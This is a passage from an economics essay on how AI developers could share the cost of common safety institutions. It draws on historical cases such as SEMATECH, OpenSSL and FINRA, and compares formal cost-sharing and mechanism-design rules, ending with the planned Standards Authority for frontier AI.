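Despite the federal match, LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left soon afterwards, partly because the consortium had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to helping equipment suppliers. Public money makes membership cheaper, but a company still leaves if it gets too little for its dues. The remaining members gave up the federal subsidy after 1996 and funded the consortium themselves. This suggests that the subsidy mattered more for starting SEMATECH than for keeping it going,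 or that it had been partly unnecessary.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Spending would be expected to fall if shared projects replaced work that several companies had been duplicating, so lower spending by members is not by itself a sign of free-riding.

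SEMATECH's dues were far higher than those of today's AI institutions. At its rate of 1% of sales, OpenAI would owe about $130 million on its 2025 sales of about $13 billion, or 260 times what a member apparently pays the Frontier Model Forum. SEMATECH's cap on dues would reduce that to 30 times. However, SEMATECH ran an expensive research programme, which the Forum does not.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

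OpenSSL is free software that encrypts internet traffic. By 2014 a large share of secure websites relied on it, including those of some very rich companies. Steve Marquess, who ran the project's fundraising foundation, reported that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting contracts, but never as much as $1 million in a year, and only one developer worked on the software full time.

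In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Within weeks, 13 technology companies had joined the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund to support OpenSSL and other neglected software. Each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, for a combined $3.9 million. The companies included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which are now four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members.

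Companies that relied on OpenSSL started paying for its maintenance after Heartbleed showed them how much they would lose if nobody maintained it, and made their earlier failure to pay embarrassing. The software was no more useful to them than before, and the sums were so small for them that cost can hardly have held them back. More probably, nobody in charge of a budget had thought about it, which is a different problem from the deliberate free-riding in the models. A shared institution for AI could suffer from the same neglect if its work is dull and its failures are invisible.

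### What made the difference

Two of the three cases followed a disaster, but the sums contributed were very different. The 13 companies in the software fund together pledged $1.3 million a year, while the nuclear operators came to pay about $100 million. The operators needed a far more expensive service. They also faced mutual liability, an insurer that required membership and a regulator that could close their plants, and these pressures continued after memories of the accident had faded. The software companies' only reasons to contribute were their dependence on the code and some bad publicity.

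AI developers share a reputation, as the nuclear operators did, and compete directly, as the chipmakers did. But no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents. Judging by these cases, a public scare might persuade them to set up a fund quickly, but a large and lasting budget would probably need an insurer, a regulator or a government contribution.

Three cases are a weak basis for that conclusion, partly because successful examples are much easier to find than failures. People write histories of institutions that somebody funded. A tribunal that five companies discussed but never founded has no accounts, staff or archive to study. OpenSSL's years of underfunding are an exception, and we know about them only because volunteers had written the software anyway and it later failed in public.

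Looking only at successful institutions would miss cases like offshore drilling. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission urged the industry to create a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. The companies instead set up a Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby group. They had a visible disaster, a damaged reputation and a regulator, but they also competed with one another and guarded their technology.

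Laboratory experiments avoid this bias because they count every group. Fehr and Gächter's results include the two of their ten stable groups that did not get close to full contributions even with punishment. A comparable study of industries would have to collect proposals for shared institutions from commission reports, trade journals and company announcements, then check how many received any money.

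## Rules for sharing the cost

American nuclear operators pay dues that rise with their number of reactors, and SEMATECH's members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales. A company can get around such rules by leaving the arrangement while continuing to use the institution, or by staying and understating what the institution is worth to it. Rules that prevent one of these often don't prevent the other.

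### Why a voluntary pact unravels

In the logarithmic example, each of five identical developers values the institution at 10 ln G. Without an agreement they contribute $10 million in total, though $50 million would be best for them jointly. If k of them sign a pact and choose the budget that is best for the signatories, each signatory pays $10 million, the budget is k × $10 million, and the others free-ride.

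If one signatory leaves, the rest cut the budget by $10 million. The leaver saves its $10 million and loses benefits worth 10 ln(k/(k − 1)):

| Signatories before one leaves | Budget before and after ($ million) | Benefit the leaver loses ($ million) | Gain from leaving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, then 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 30, then 20 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 40, then 30 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 50, then 40 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

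A member always gains by leaving the pact, and gains most when everyone has joined. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce. In both of his models, such treaties improve little on free-riding when many countries share the resource.

A developer's choice to leave the pact also depends on how many others it expects to leave too. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) shows that leaving is profitable as long as the number of others who leave does not exceed a critical number. In the example, leaving the full pact is profitable if no more than two of the other four developers also leave and the rest keep their pact going. With ten developers, it is profitable even if five of the other nine also leave. The critical number rises faster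 than the size of the group, which Saijo and Yamato take as support for Olson's view of large groups.

If developers look further ahead, the pact may stop unravelling at three members. Two signatories paying $10 million each would be $1.1 million worse off than with no pact, so they would dissolve it. A company in a three-member pact will stay if it foresees this. The budget is then $30 million, and the surplus loss falls from $40.5 million to $5.5 million. But each outsider does $10 million better than each signatory, so all five developers have a reason to hold back and let others sign.

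### A pact that starts only when everyone joins

If the pact takes effect only when all five developers sign, none of them gains by staying out. If one refuses, there is no agreement, and each developer gives $2 million to a $10 million budget. If all five sign, each pays $10 million towards a $50 million budget and is about $8.1 million better off than without the agreement. Signing costs a developer nothing if another refuses, because the pact then doesn't take effect.

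The clause works only if developers believe it will be enforced. If one developer refuses, the other four could still gain $5.9 million each by forming their own pact, so they have a strong reason to waive the clause. The refuser would then get a $40 million institution without paying for it. The clause is therefore credible only if the four cannot waive it or would lose something by doing so.

Bargaining doesn't remove this problem. According to the Coase theorem, parties that can negotiate freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that when participation is truly voluntary, each party first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain.

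The $30 million tribunal, worth $10 million to each of five developers, shows what can go wrong. Three developers would only break even, so suppose that it takes four to found it. A developer that attends the talks gains $2.5 million if exactly three others attend, because the tribunal then depends on it. If all four others attend, it pays $6 million for a tribunal it would have had anyway. If p is the chance that each developer attends, and all are equally reluctant, then:

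2.5 × 4p³(1 − p) = 6 × p⁴

This gives p = 62.5%, so the tribunal opens only 38% of the time. In other equilibria, exactly four developers attend and the tribunal always opens, but each developer would prefer to be the fifth, who stays away.

In their model, Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even a very small cost of negotiating can eliminate the efficient outcome. They outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. Five developers are harder to bring together than two. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties always reach an efficient contract in their model, but that voluntary participation can prevent one when there are three or more.

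Excluding non-payers helps less than it may seem to, because a party can stay away while others build a club good and then negotiate for access, as Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) point out in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. Suppose four developers each pay $7.5 million to set up the tribunal, and the fifth asks to join once it is open. Admitting the fifth costs the founders nothing, so they gain from any fee it pays. If the two sides evenly split the $10 million that access is worth, the latecomer pays $5 million, less than the $6 million it would have paid as a founder. The founders should therefore set a high fee for late entry before the tribunal opens and commit to not discounting it.

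Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because the worst credible form of cheating is to behave like an outsider. His example of a successful deterrent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, whose members threatened to restrict trade with non-members. The threat was credible mainly because members wanted to restrict that trade anyway, fearing that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

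Developers would likewise need a penalty that members are willing to impose. Members might be willing to withhold a certification mark, since they may gain the excluded company's customers, but this could also tempt them to exclude rivals that have paid. Barrett adds that sanctions are fair only against free-riders, not against countries that have no stake in the common good. A small company that would gain almost nothing from a standard has some claim to the same exemption.

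### Equal, proportional and Lindahl shares

Now suppose the five developers, A to E, value the institution differently, with a equal to 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 respectively. If each decides alone, A pays $20 million and the others free-ride. The joint optimum is still $50 million. Moving to it would add $15.8 million to their combined surplus, and the sharing rule determines how that gain is divided.

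Equal shares are simple and suit developers with similar interests. Shares based on revenue roughly reflect what each company can afford, and shares based on computing power may reflect the danger each company's models pose. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each party's share of the cost equal its share of the marginal benefit. Under this rule, A would pay 40 cents of each dollar of the budget, B and C 20 cents each, and D and E 10 cents each. All five would then want a budget of $50 million.

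The table compares the four rules. Each cell gives a developer's payment, followed by its gain or loss compared with free-riding, in millions of dollars. The shares of revenue and computing power are invented.

| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | Lindahl shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a = 20) | 10 (+28.3) | 25 (+13.3) | 15 (+23.3) | 20 (+18.3) |
| B (a = 10) | 10 (−0.8) | 5 (+4.2) | 15 (−5.8) | 10 (−0.8) |
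| C (a = 10) | 10 (−0.8) | 10 (−0.8) | 5 (+4.2) | 10 (−0.8) |
| D (a = 5) | 10 (−5.4) | 7.5 (−2.9) | 12.5 (−7.9) | 5 (−0.4) |
| E (a = 5) | 10 (−5.4) | 2.5 (+2.1) | 2.5 (+2.1) | 5 (−0.4) |

Revenue and computing power are easier to observe than benefits, but they can be poor substitutes. Here D has a large business and little use for the institution, so it loses under both rules. Companies can also understate both measures. A company that sells AI inside a search engine or an office suite can attribute most of the income to the older product, and one that rents chips can argue that their owner should count them. A levy on computing power should in principle discourage its use, but $50 million a year is too little to affect companies that spend billions on it.

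Lindahl shares look fairest because each developer pays in proportion to what it gets. But compared with free-riding, B and C each lose about $0.84 million, and D and E each lose about $0.42 million. Under free-riding, they had a $20 million institution without paying for it, and the extra $30 million in funding is worth slightly less to them than their bills.

A would have to take over about $2.5 million of the other four's bills for them to break even, and it would still be $15.8 million better off. If the five instead split the gain equally, A would pay $35.2 million, B and C $6 million each, and D and E $1.4 million each. A would then pay 70% of the cost for 40% of the benefit. It would probably object, and the others could answer that it is still better off than before.

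A has a reply if it can credibly threaten to stop paying. B and C would then fund $10 million between them. Compared with that outcome, Lindahl shares make everyone better off: A by $12.2 million, B and C by $11.1 million each, and D and E by $3 million each. A dispute over fair shares is therefore partly about what will happen if the talks fail.

### What side payments cannot do

Side payments can make a complete pact better for everyone than no pact, but they can't stop a developer from leaving a pact that will carry on without it. If B leaves, the other four fund $40 million and B loses only $2.2 million of benefit, so B will stay only if its bill is no higher than that. The corresponding limits are $10.2 million for A and $0.5 million each for D and E. Together, the five can be charged $15.7 million before one of them gains by leaving, but the institution needs $50 million. Neither dividing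 the bill differently nor having developers pay one another can close that gap.

Barrett likewise concludes that compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation treaties can sustain when they have to enforce themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to reduce their emissions. This replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut emissions with that of getting them to pay.

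Something has to deter developers from leaving. The clause that requires all five to take part could do this if the developers believe it will be enforced. So could a members-only benefit, or a levy that every developer must pay by law, whoever collects it. A levy works with any of the four sharing rules, although the developers that lose under the chosen rule will lobby against it. If outsiders benefit too, the government can set the levy above the $50 million that suits the developers.

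In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for concentrating on targets and timetables before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. Barrett suggests separate but linked agreements for individual gases. AI developers could similarly use a certification mark to fund a standard, and leave the institutions that are hardest to enforce to a separate agreement. Otherwise, a dispute over who should pay for incident reports could hold up everything else.

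### Getting developers to reveal what they would gain

Setting Lindahl shares requires someone to know each developer's a. If the institution asks developers for this value and bills each one for what it reports, the budget is the sum of the reports, and developers face the same choice as in the original contribution game. Developer A reports 20, the others report nothing, and the budget stays at $20 million.

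Economists have designed rules that do better, and the table shows how four of them would perform with developers A to E. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Budget | Developers pay | A sponsor pays | Who does worse than when free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing by reported value | 20 | 20 | 0 | Nobody |
| Clarke tax, with equal cost shares | 50 | 52 | 0 | B, C, D and E |
| Groves–Ledyard | 50 | 50 | 0 | B, C, D and E |
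| Matching at $4 for each dollar | 100 | 20 | 80 | Nobody |
| Quadratic funding | 50 | 13 | 37 | Nobody |

The rules that rely on the developers' own money reach the right budget but leave four of the five developers worse off, so those four would not join voluntarily. The rules that leave nobody worse off need a sponsor with a lot of money.

Saijo and Yamato show that this difficulty is general. They note that much of the theory assumed everyone must take part in the designer's rule. In one of their examples, two people have logarithmic benefits like those used here and pay Lindahl shares, but each does better by staying out if the other takes part. The range of cases in which everyone wants to join shrinks as the group grows, and eventually vanishes.

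The Clarke tax, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, charges each party for the effect its reported value has on everyone else. Theodore Groves described a wider family of such rules in 1973. Suppose the $30 million tribunal is worth $10 million to each of two developers and $3 million to each of the other three. The total is $29 million, which is less than the cost, so they shouldn't build it. If they did, each would pay $6 million. Under Clarke's rule, all five report a value, and they build the tribunal if the reported values total at least $30 million. A developer whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss it causes the other four.

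If all five developers report honestly, the tribunal does not go ahead. Without any one of the low-value developers, the other four would have a combined net gain of $2 million (4 + 4 − 3 − 3), so each low-value developer's report blocks the project and it pays a $2 million tax. It prefers that to losing $3 million if the tribunal went ahead. Every developer does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. But the three low-value developers pay $6 million in tax between them, and there is still no tribunal. The money has to leave the group, because developers that expected a refund would adjust their reports to increase it.

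Two developers can defeat the rule by colluding. If the two high-value developers each report $26 million, the tribunal goes ahead, and removing either report alone would not change that, so neither developer pays tax. They gain $4 million each, and the other three lose $3 million each. Such a plan would be hard to arrange among thousands of taxpayers but easy for two of five competitors, although it might break competition law.

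**The Groves–Ledyard rule.** In 1977 Groves and John Ledyard solved the budget problem by giving up the requirement that honesty be best whatever the others do. Each developer submits a request rᵢ, an amount that it wants to add to the budget, and the requests add up to G. It then pays:

G/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n) × (rᵢ − r̄)² − s² ]

Here r̄ is the average of the other developers' requests, s² is their variance, and γ is a penalty rate that the designer chooses. A developer pays an equal share of the budget, plus a charge for asking for much more or less than the others, minus an allowance for how much the others disagree among themselves. The payments always add up to G. In equilibrium, the marginal benefits add up to 1, as Samuelson's condition requires.

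With γ at 0.05 and amounts in millions of dollars, A requests 14, B and C request 10 each, and D and E request 8 each, for a budget of $50 million. A pays only $10.5 million, while D and E each pay almost $10 million for an institution they value half as much as B and C do. This leaves D and E each $5.4 million worse off than they would be by free-riding. The developers also have to find the equilibrium, either by repeatedly adjusting their requests or by knowing each other well. But if they know each other well, D and E can also save money by agreeing to lower their requests together.

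Under a matching rule, a sponsor adds n − 1 dollars for every dollar a developer gives, or $4 with five developers. Each dollar given then buys $5 of provision, so a developer stops giving when 5 × b′(G) = 1, which is Samuelson's condition for five identical developers. Together the developers give $10 million and the sponsor gives $40 million. An unconditional grant would have to cover the whole $50 million, because it would crowd out the developers' own contributions.

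The same matching rate works badly when developers differ. Developer A keeps contributing until the budget reaches $100 million, twice the joint optimum. The right rates would be $1.50 for A, $4 for B and C, and $9 for D and E, but the sponsor could set them only if it knew the developers' values. Developers can also collect matching money for work they would have done anyway by relabelling part of their in-house safety spending as a contribution.

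Identical developers could match each other's contributions without a sponsor if each pledged a dollar for every dollar that another gives. All five would then pay $10 million each, for a budget of $50 million. One developer would gain nothing by refusing to pledge, because it would still end up giving $10 million, which the other four would match. But a second developer that refused would be $2.8 million better off. The two refusers would give $5 million each, the other three would pay $10 million each, and the budget would drop to $40 million.

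**Quadratic funding.** Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed this rule in 2018. It sets the budget by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result:

G = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

A sponsor pays the difference between the total budget, G, and what the contributors gave. This rule reaches the joint optimum even when developers differ and nobody knows how much each one values the institution, because a developer that values it less automatically gets a higher matching rate. With five identical developers, each gives $2 million and the sponsor adds $40 million, for a budget of $50 million. If the developers had to fund the subsidy themselves in equal shares, a developer that contributed more would also owe more toward the subsidy, and the budget would reach only $27.8 million.

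The subsidy grows with the number of contributors, so a company can increase it by posing as several. If one of the five splits its $2 million equally between two subsidiaries, the budget rises to $58.6 million, and the sponsor pays the increase. Identity checks would prevent this, but they would not prevent real companies from coordinating their contributions. If all five agree to give $10 million each, the budget reaches $250 million, of which the sponsor pays $200 million. A government might accept this, because $250 million was also the social optimum in the earlier example with large benefits to outsiders, but a foundation that had budgeted $40 million would object.

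A **dominant assurance contract**, which Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998, is an assurance contract that pays signers a bonus if too few parties sign. A sponsor could offer to set up the $30 million tribunal if all five developers sign and pay $7 million each, and otherwise to give each signer $1 million. If the other four sign, the fifth developer gains $3 million by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of them refuses, it still gains $1 million by signing. Signing is therefore each developer's best choice whatever the others do. If all five sign, the sponsor keeps the remaining $5 million for taking the risk.

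The sponsor has to know roughly what the tribunal is worth to each developer. A developer that values it at less than $7 million may refuse, and the sponsor would then owe the others a total of $4 million. Developers that trust each other could also make the offer fail on purpose. Four would sign and one would refuse, and the five would then build the tribunal themselves for $30 million, gaining $24 million between them instead of $15 million. Developers that can do this don't need the sponsor, so the contract is most useful for those that want a tribunal but doubt each other and have no plan of their own.

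### Proposals for AI companies

Writers on AI policy have proposed several ways for developers to share costs, but most of these proposals are not meant to fund a standards body or a tribunal.

An insurance mandate comes closest to a levy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring by law that only the few developers at the frontier carry insurance, for at least about $2 billion each and only against named catastrophic risks. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a firm owns to insure itself. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

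Membership of the mutual would in effect be compulsory, which solves the problem of developers leaving. In the five-developer example, the mutual would also bear the insured losses of all five, so it would count any reduction in those losses from safety research in full, whereas a developer acting alone counts only its own gain, a fifth of the total. The proposal describes this as a way of forcing developers into a joint venture on safety research.

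Insurers told the paper's author, Cristian Trout, that they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit a year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. If a mutual charged five developers 6% on $2 billion each, it would collect $600 million a year, and a $50 million research budget would be a twelfth of that. However, the right price for policies above a few hundred million dollars is unknown, and Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in the idea.

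The mutual would not fund everything developers need in common. It would have little reason to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products, or for a tribunal that didn't reduce claims. It might even resist higher standards. Where courts judge negligence against normal industry practice, a single insurer can limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

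A compensation fund would collect money for victims instead of research. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) propose guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect bank deposits. The AI industry would pay into the schemes, which would compensate people harmed by an AI system in ways that nobody could have foreseen, since courts often refuse to hold anyone liable for such harm. They lean towards compulsory membership, because the least reliable companies are the most likely to join a voluntary scheme. They also want companies to pay in advance, because companies billed after a disaster would already be in difficulty.

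The sharing rule matters more here than for a standards body because it affects how careful each developer is. Suppose one of five developers cuts corners and raises its annual chance of causing $1 billion in claims from 1% to 2%. Expected claims rise by $10 million a year. If all five pay equal shares, the careless developer pays only $2 million of that. If each pays according to its own risk, it pays the full $10 million. Trout considers compensation funds financed by a fixed tax, such as the American oil spill fund with its charge on each barrel, the form of insurance that most encourages carelessness. Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour risk-based charges because they discourage carelessness, but admit that such charges are complicated. For frontier AI, nobody yet has the accident data to calculate them well.

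Developers who sign a windfall clause promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI, and they pay nothing unless they make such profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. The clause is mainly meant to make winning the AI race less valuable, so that developers spend more on safety.

The model adds the clause to the 2016 race described earlier, in which the most capable developer wins and may cause a disaster. Suppose five developers know each other's capabilities during the race, each regards a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster, and the most capable developer's lead can be at most twice the ground a developer would lose by taking full safety precautions. In the model, the average chance of disaster is then 45%, and a pledge to give away the entire windfall cuts it to zero. Developers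 would sign before the race begins if they regarded giving the money away as less than about 67% as bad as a disaster. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 23% and the limit is about 42%, so the clause is easier to accept when the race is more dangerous.

Developers that sign a windfall clause early usually have little reason to withdraw when they learn who is ahead in the race, although the leader would like to weaken the clause. Collecting the money is harder, because a company that had won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause also pays nothing until somebody wins, so it can't meet a standards body's costs this year. Developers could combine it with modest annual dues, but the model does not cover that.

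Credits would let companies contribute work instead of money. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes an "evaluate-to-publish" system for journals that accept papers from AI research agents. The people or organisations operating the agents earn credits by providing adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them when they submit papers. Submissions that need more evaluation require more credits.

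A testing body could adapt the idea for frontier developers. A company would earn credits by writing test questions, checking other companies' results or lending computing power, and spend them to have its own models tested. This would make contributions in kind easier to compare, and a developer that contributed nothing would lose access to testing. The body would still need cash to pay its staff, and credits could not restrict access to anything it published openly.

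Törnberg warns that credits may lead to superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers, and suggests reviewing the reviews. That safeguard is weak with only five developers. Two companies could approve each other's poor work and then each other's reviews, and a third that noticed might keep quiet because it needed their credits for its next model.

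## A neutral referee that collects, verifies and rules

Companies that judge one another's work may approve poor work because they need one another's credits, or condemn good work because they compete for the same customers. A neutral referee has neither motive, as long as the companies it judges can't cut off its income. American brokerage firms already pay for such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and three leading AI developers want to build something similar.

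### The referee's tasks

Someone has to set the institution's budget before anyone can divide it. Developers have reason to understate what the institution is worth to them, so a referee might do better to look at what they spend on testing. Somebody other than the referee should approve the total, because the referee is biased toward a larger budget, which means more staff and better pay.

To assess each developer's share, the referee needs figures on revenue or computing power that developers may not want to show each other. It can collect these in confidence. But under a levy of 1% of revenue, anyone who saw a developer's bill could work out its revenue, so the referee should publish only the total and the names of the developers that have paid.

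Verification has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a developer can save S by understating its revenue, and an audit would catch it with probability p. If caught, it repays S and also pays a fine F. Cheating then gains it nothing if:

p × (S + F) ≥ S

If free-riding saves $2 million and the chance of an audit is 25%, the fine must be at least $6 million to deter it. If the chance rises to 50%, a $2 million fine is enough. Checking whether a developer has followed a safety standard is harder, because auditors need access to unreleased models and to the people who build them.

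A developer that disputes its bill or an audit finding needs somewhere to appeal, and two developers in dispute need a ruling that both will accept. The staff who bring a charge shouldn't also decide the case.

The referee must also penalise or exclude those that break the rules, which an outsider is better placed to do than the members. In the repeated linear game, the four loyal developers did better by forgiving a defaulter than by punishing it. A referee with no stake in those payments doesn't have that incentive to forgive.

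### Why an outsider might keep the penalties

The economist Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave a different reason for bringing in an outsider. He considered people who produce something together when nobody can observe each person's effort, only the joint result. Suppose member i receives sᵢ(x) of a result worth x. It works harder until the extra money it receives just covers its extra cost. For the team to do as well as possible, each member must receive a whole dollar for every extra dollar of results:

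s₁′(x) = s₂′(x) = … = sₙ′(x) = 1

But if the members divide exactly x among themselves, their shares of an extra dollar add up to one dollar, not n:

s₁′(x) + s₂′(x) + … + sₙ′(x) = 1

Both conditions can hold only if the team has one member. Holmström concluded that a team that always divides everything it produces among its members cannot reach efficiency. Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews later found exceptions in which such a team reaches or nearly reaches it.

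Developers who contribute engineers' time or incident reports resemble Holmström's team, because the referee can judge the total but not who held back. In the logarithmic example, each of the five should keep contributing until another dollar is worth only 20 cents to it. To do so willingly, each needs a reward of 80 cents for every dollar the total rises, or $4 for all five. Payments among the developers can't fund these rewards, because whatever one receives, another has to pay.

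Holmström proposed penalising the whole team when the result falls short and letting an outsider keep the money. Suppose each of five developers leaves an $8 million deposit with the referee, which returns it only if contributions reach the optimal $50 million. A developer that gives nothing while the other four give $10 million each saves $10 million but loses $2.2 million of benefit and its deposit, which leaves it $0.2 million worse off than if it had paid. If the referee instead shared the forfeited $40 million equally among the five, each would get its $8 million back and the deposits would not deter free-riding.

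The arrangement is fragile because if four developers together fall more than about $0.3 million short, the fifth does better to give nothing and lose its deposit than to make up the difference. If the referee wrongly finds a shortfall one year in 20, the developers together lose an average of about $2 million a year.

A referee that keeps the penalties profits when the team fails. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that it could bribe a member to withhold its contribution. In the example, a bribe of about $240,000 would persuade one developer, and the referee would collect $40 million. The penalties should therefore go to someone other than the referee, such as the national treasury.

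If the referee can see what each developer contributes, it doesn't need group penalties. It can instead pay each developer 80 cents for every dollar that developer contributes and charge the other four 20 cents each. These payments balance, and all five developers now want to keep contributing until the total reaches $50 million. Developers hardly need Holmström's outsider for cash dues, which are easy to verify, but they may need one for lent engineers and incident reports.

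### Who pays the referee?

The referee is itself a public good, because all five developers benefit from enforcement no matter who pays for it. Each is therefore tempted to leave the cost to the others, which social scientists call second-order free-riding.

Funding the referee can be a smaller problem than the original one. In the logarithmic example, a referee that raised funding from $10 million to $50 million would make each developer about $8.1 million better off. If it cost $2 million a year, any one developer would gain by paying for it alone, though each would prefer that another did. If all were equally reluctant and could not talk, there would be a 17% chance that nobody paid, compared with 53% for the $6 million test suite. If the referee cost $20 million, no developer would pay for it alone, but the five would still gain from having it, so they would have to coordinate, as with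 the tribunal.

Once the referee exists, it can add its own cost to the levy. If the referee cost $2 million, each developer would pay $10.4 million instead of $10 million, and the penalty for default would protect both budgets. This doesn't cover the cost of founding the referee, and it fails if the referee needs members' help to impose the penalty. In practice, the final enforcer is usually a state, which pays for its courts out of taxes.

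### How American brokers fund and supervise FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for about 3,200 brokerage firms, examines those firms and settles disputes. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm can't avoid FINRA's fees without giving up that business.

FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion after $150 million in rebates, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Regulatory fees made up 60%, user fees 23%, and contract work, mostly for other regulators, 17%. If members paid all the regulatory and user fees, they paid an average of about $430,000 each, not far from what a developer apparently pays the Frontier Model Forum.

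FINRA's regulatory fees depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). Using three measures makes the fees harder to avoid, because a firm that books revenue elsewhere still pays fees based on its staff and trades.

FINRA reserves half of the 22 seats on its board for public members, who cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Ten of the other seats are for the industry and one is for the chief executive. The board must file every fee change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment. The SEC also examines FINRA, and Congress's audit office reviews how well the SEC does so.

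This supervision doesn't prevent complaints about cost. US Senator Hagerty (2026) objected in March that FINRA had based a fee increase partly on the expected work of enforcing proposals that the SEC later withdrew. FINRA had collected more than it expected in both 2024 and 2025, and it returned $100 million to members in March 2026.

In 2025, FINRA conducted risk-based examinations of 970 firms and opened or continued more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations. It expelled one firm, suspended four and barred 187 people from the industry. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the fines came to $74.2 million, or about 4.5% of operating revenue.

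To limit the temptation to fine firms for money, FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, ignores them when it sets pay, and requires separate approval to spend them. It can spend fines only on certain purposes, such as investor education and new technology. The money still stays within FINRA, where it can cover costs that members' fees might otherwise cover. With 3,200 member firms, an offender recovers almost nothing this way. If five AI developers shared the benefit equally, an offender would recover a fifth of its fine, so the fine would have to be 25% larger to impose the same net cost.

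Under an SEC order, FINRA also collects a levy from brokers for a standards body it does not run, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American states and cities. FINRA's *GASB Accounting Support Fee* (2026) sets the year's total at $15.75 million, and each firm pays in proportion to its share of municipal bond trading. A broker that dislikes a rule cannot cut the board's income. The total is more than five times the Frontier Model Forum's fiscal 2025 revenue, so a similar levy could support a sizeable AI standards body, though not large-scale testing.

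Dispute resolution accounts for $59.4 million of FINRA's 2026 budget. A brokerage firm involved in a customer's arbitration case pays a surcharge of between $150 and $4,325, depending on the size of the claim. FINRA's *12901. Member Surcharge* bars the arbitrators from shifting this charge to the customer, but they do decide who pays for the hearings. FINRA's *12902. Hearing Session Fees, and Other Costs and Expenses* sets the fee at $1,125 a session for a claim between $100,000 and $500,000 heard by three arbitrators. FINRA's *Fees* lists further charges for postponements and late cancellations, which discourage delay. The parties split mediation fees equally unless they agree otherwise.

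Fees like these can't do much to fund a tribunal that hears few cases. If five developers brought three cases a year to the $30 million tribunal, it would have to charge $10 million a case to cover its costs, and few developers would file a complaint at that price. It would need to rely on dues, though it could still charge for delay.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a body modelled on FINRA to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. Hassabis ran Google's AI efforts until August and still chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he wanted funding to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" so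 that the body could afford skilled staff and computing power. His funding proposal leaves open how companies would divide the bill and what would happen to one that refused to pay.

OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

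Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

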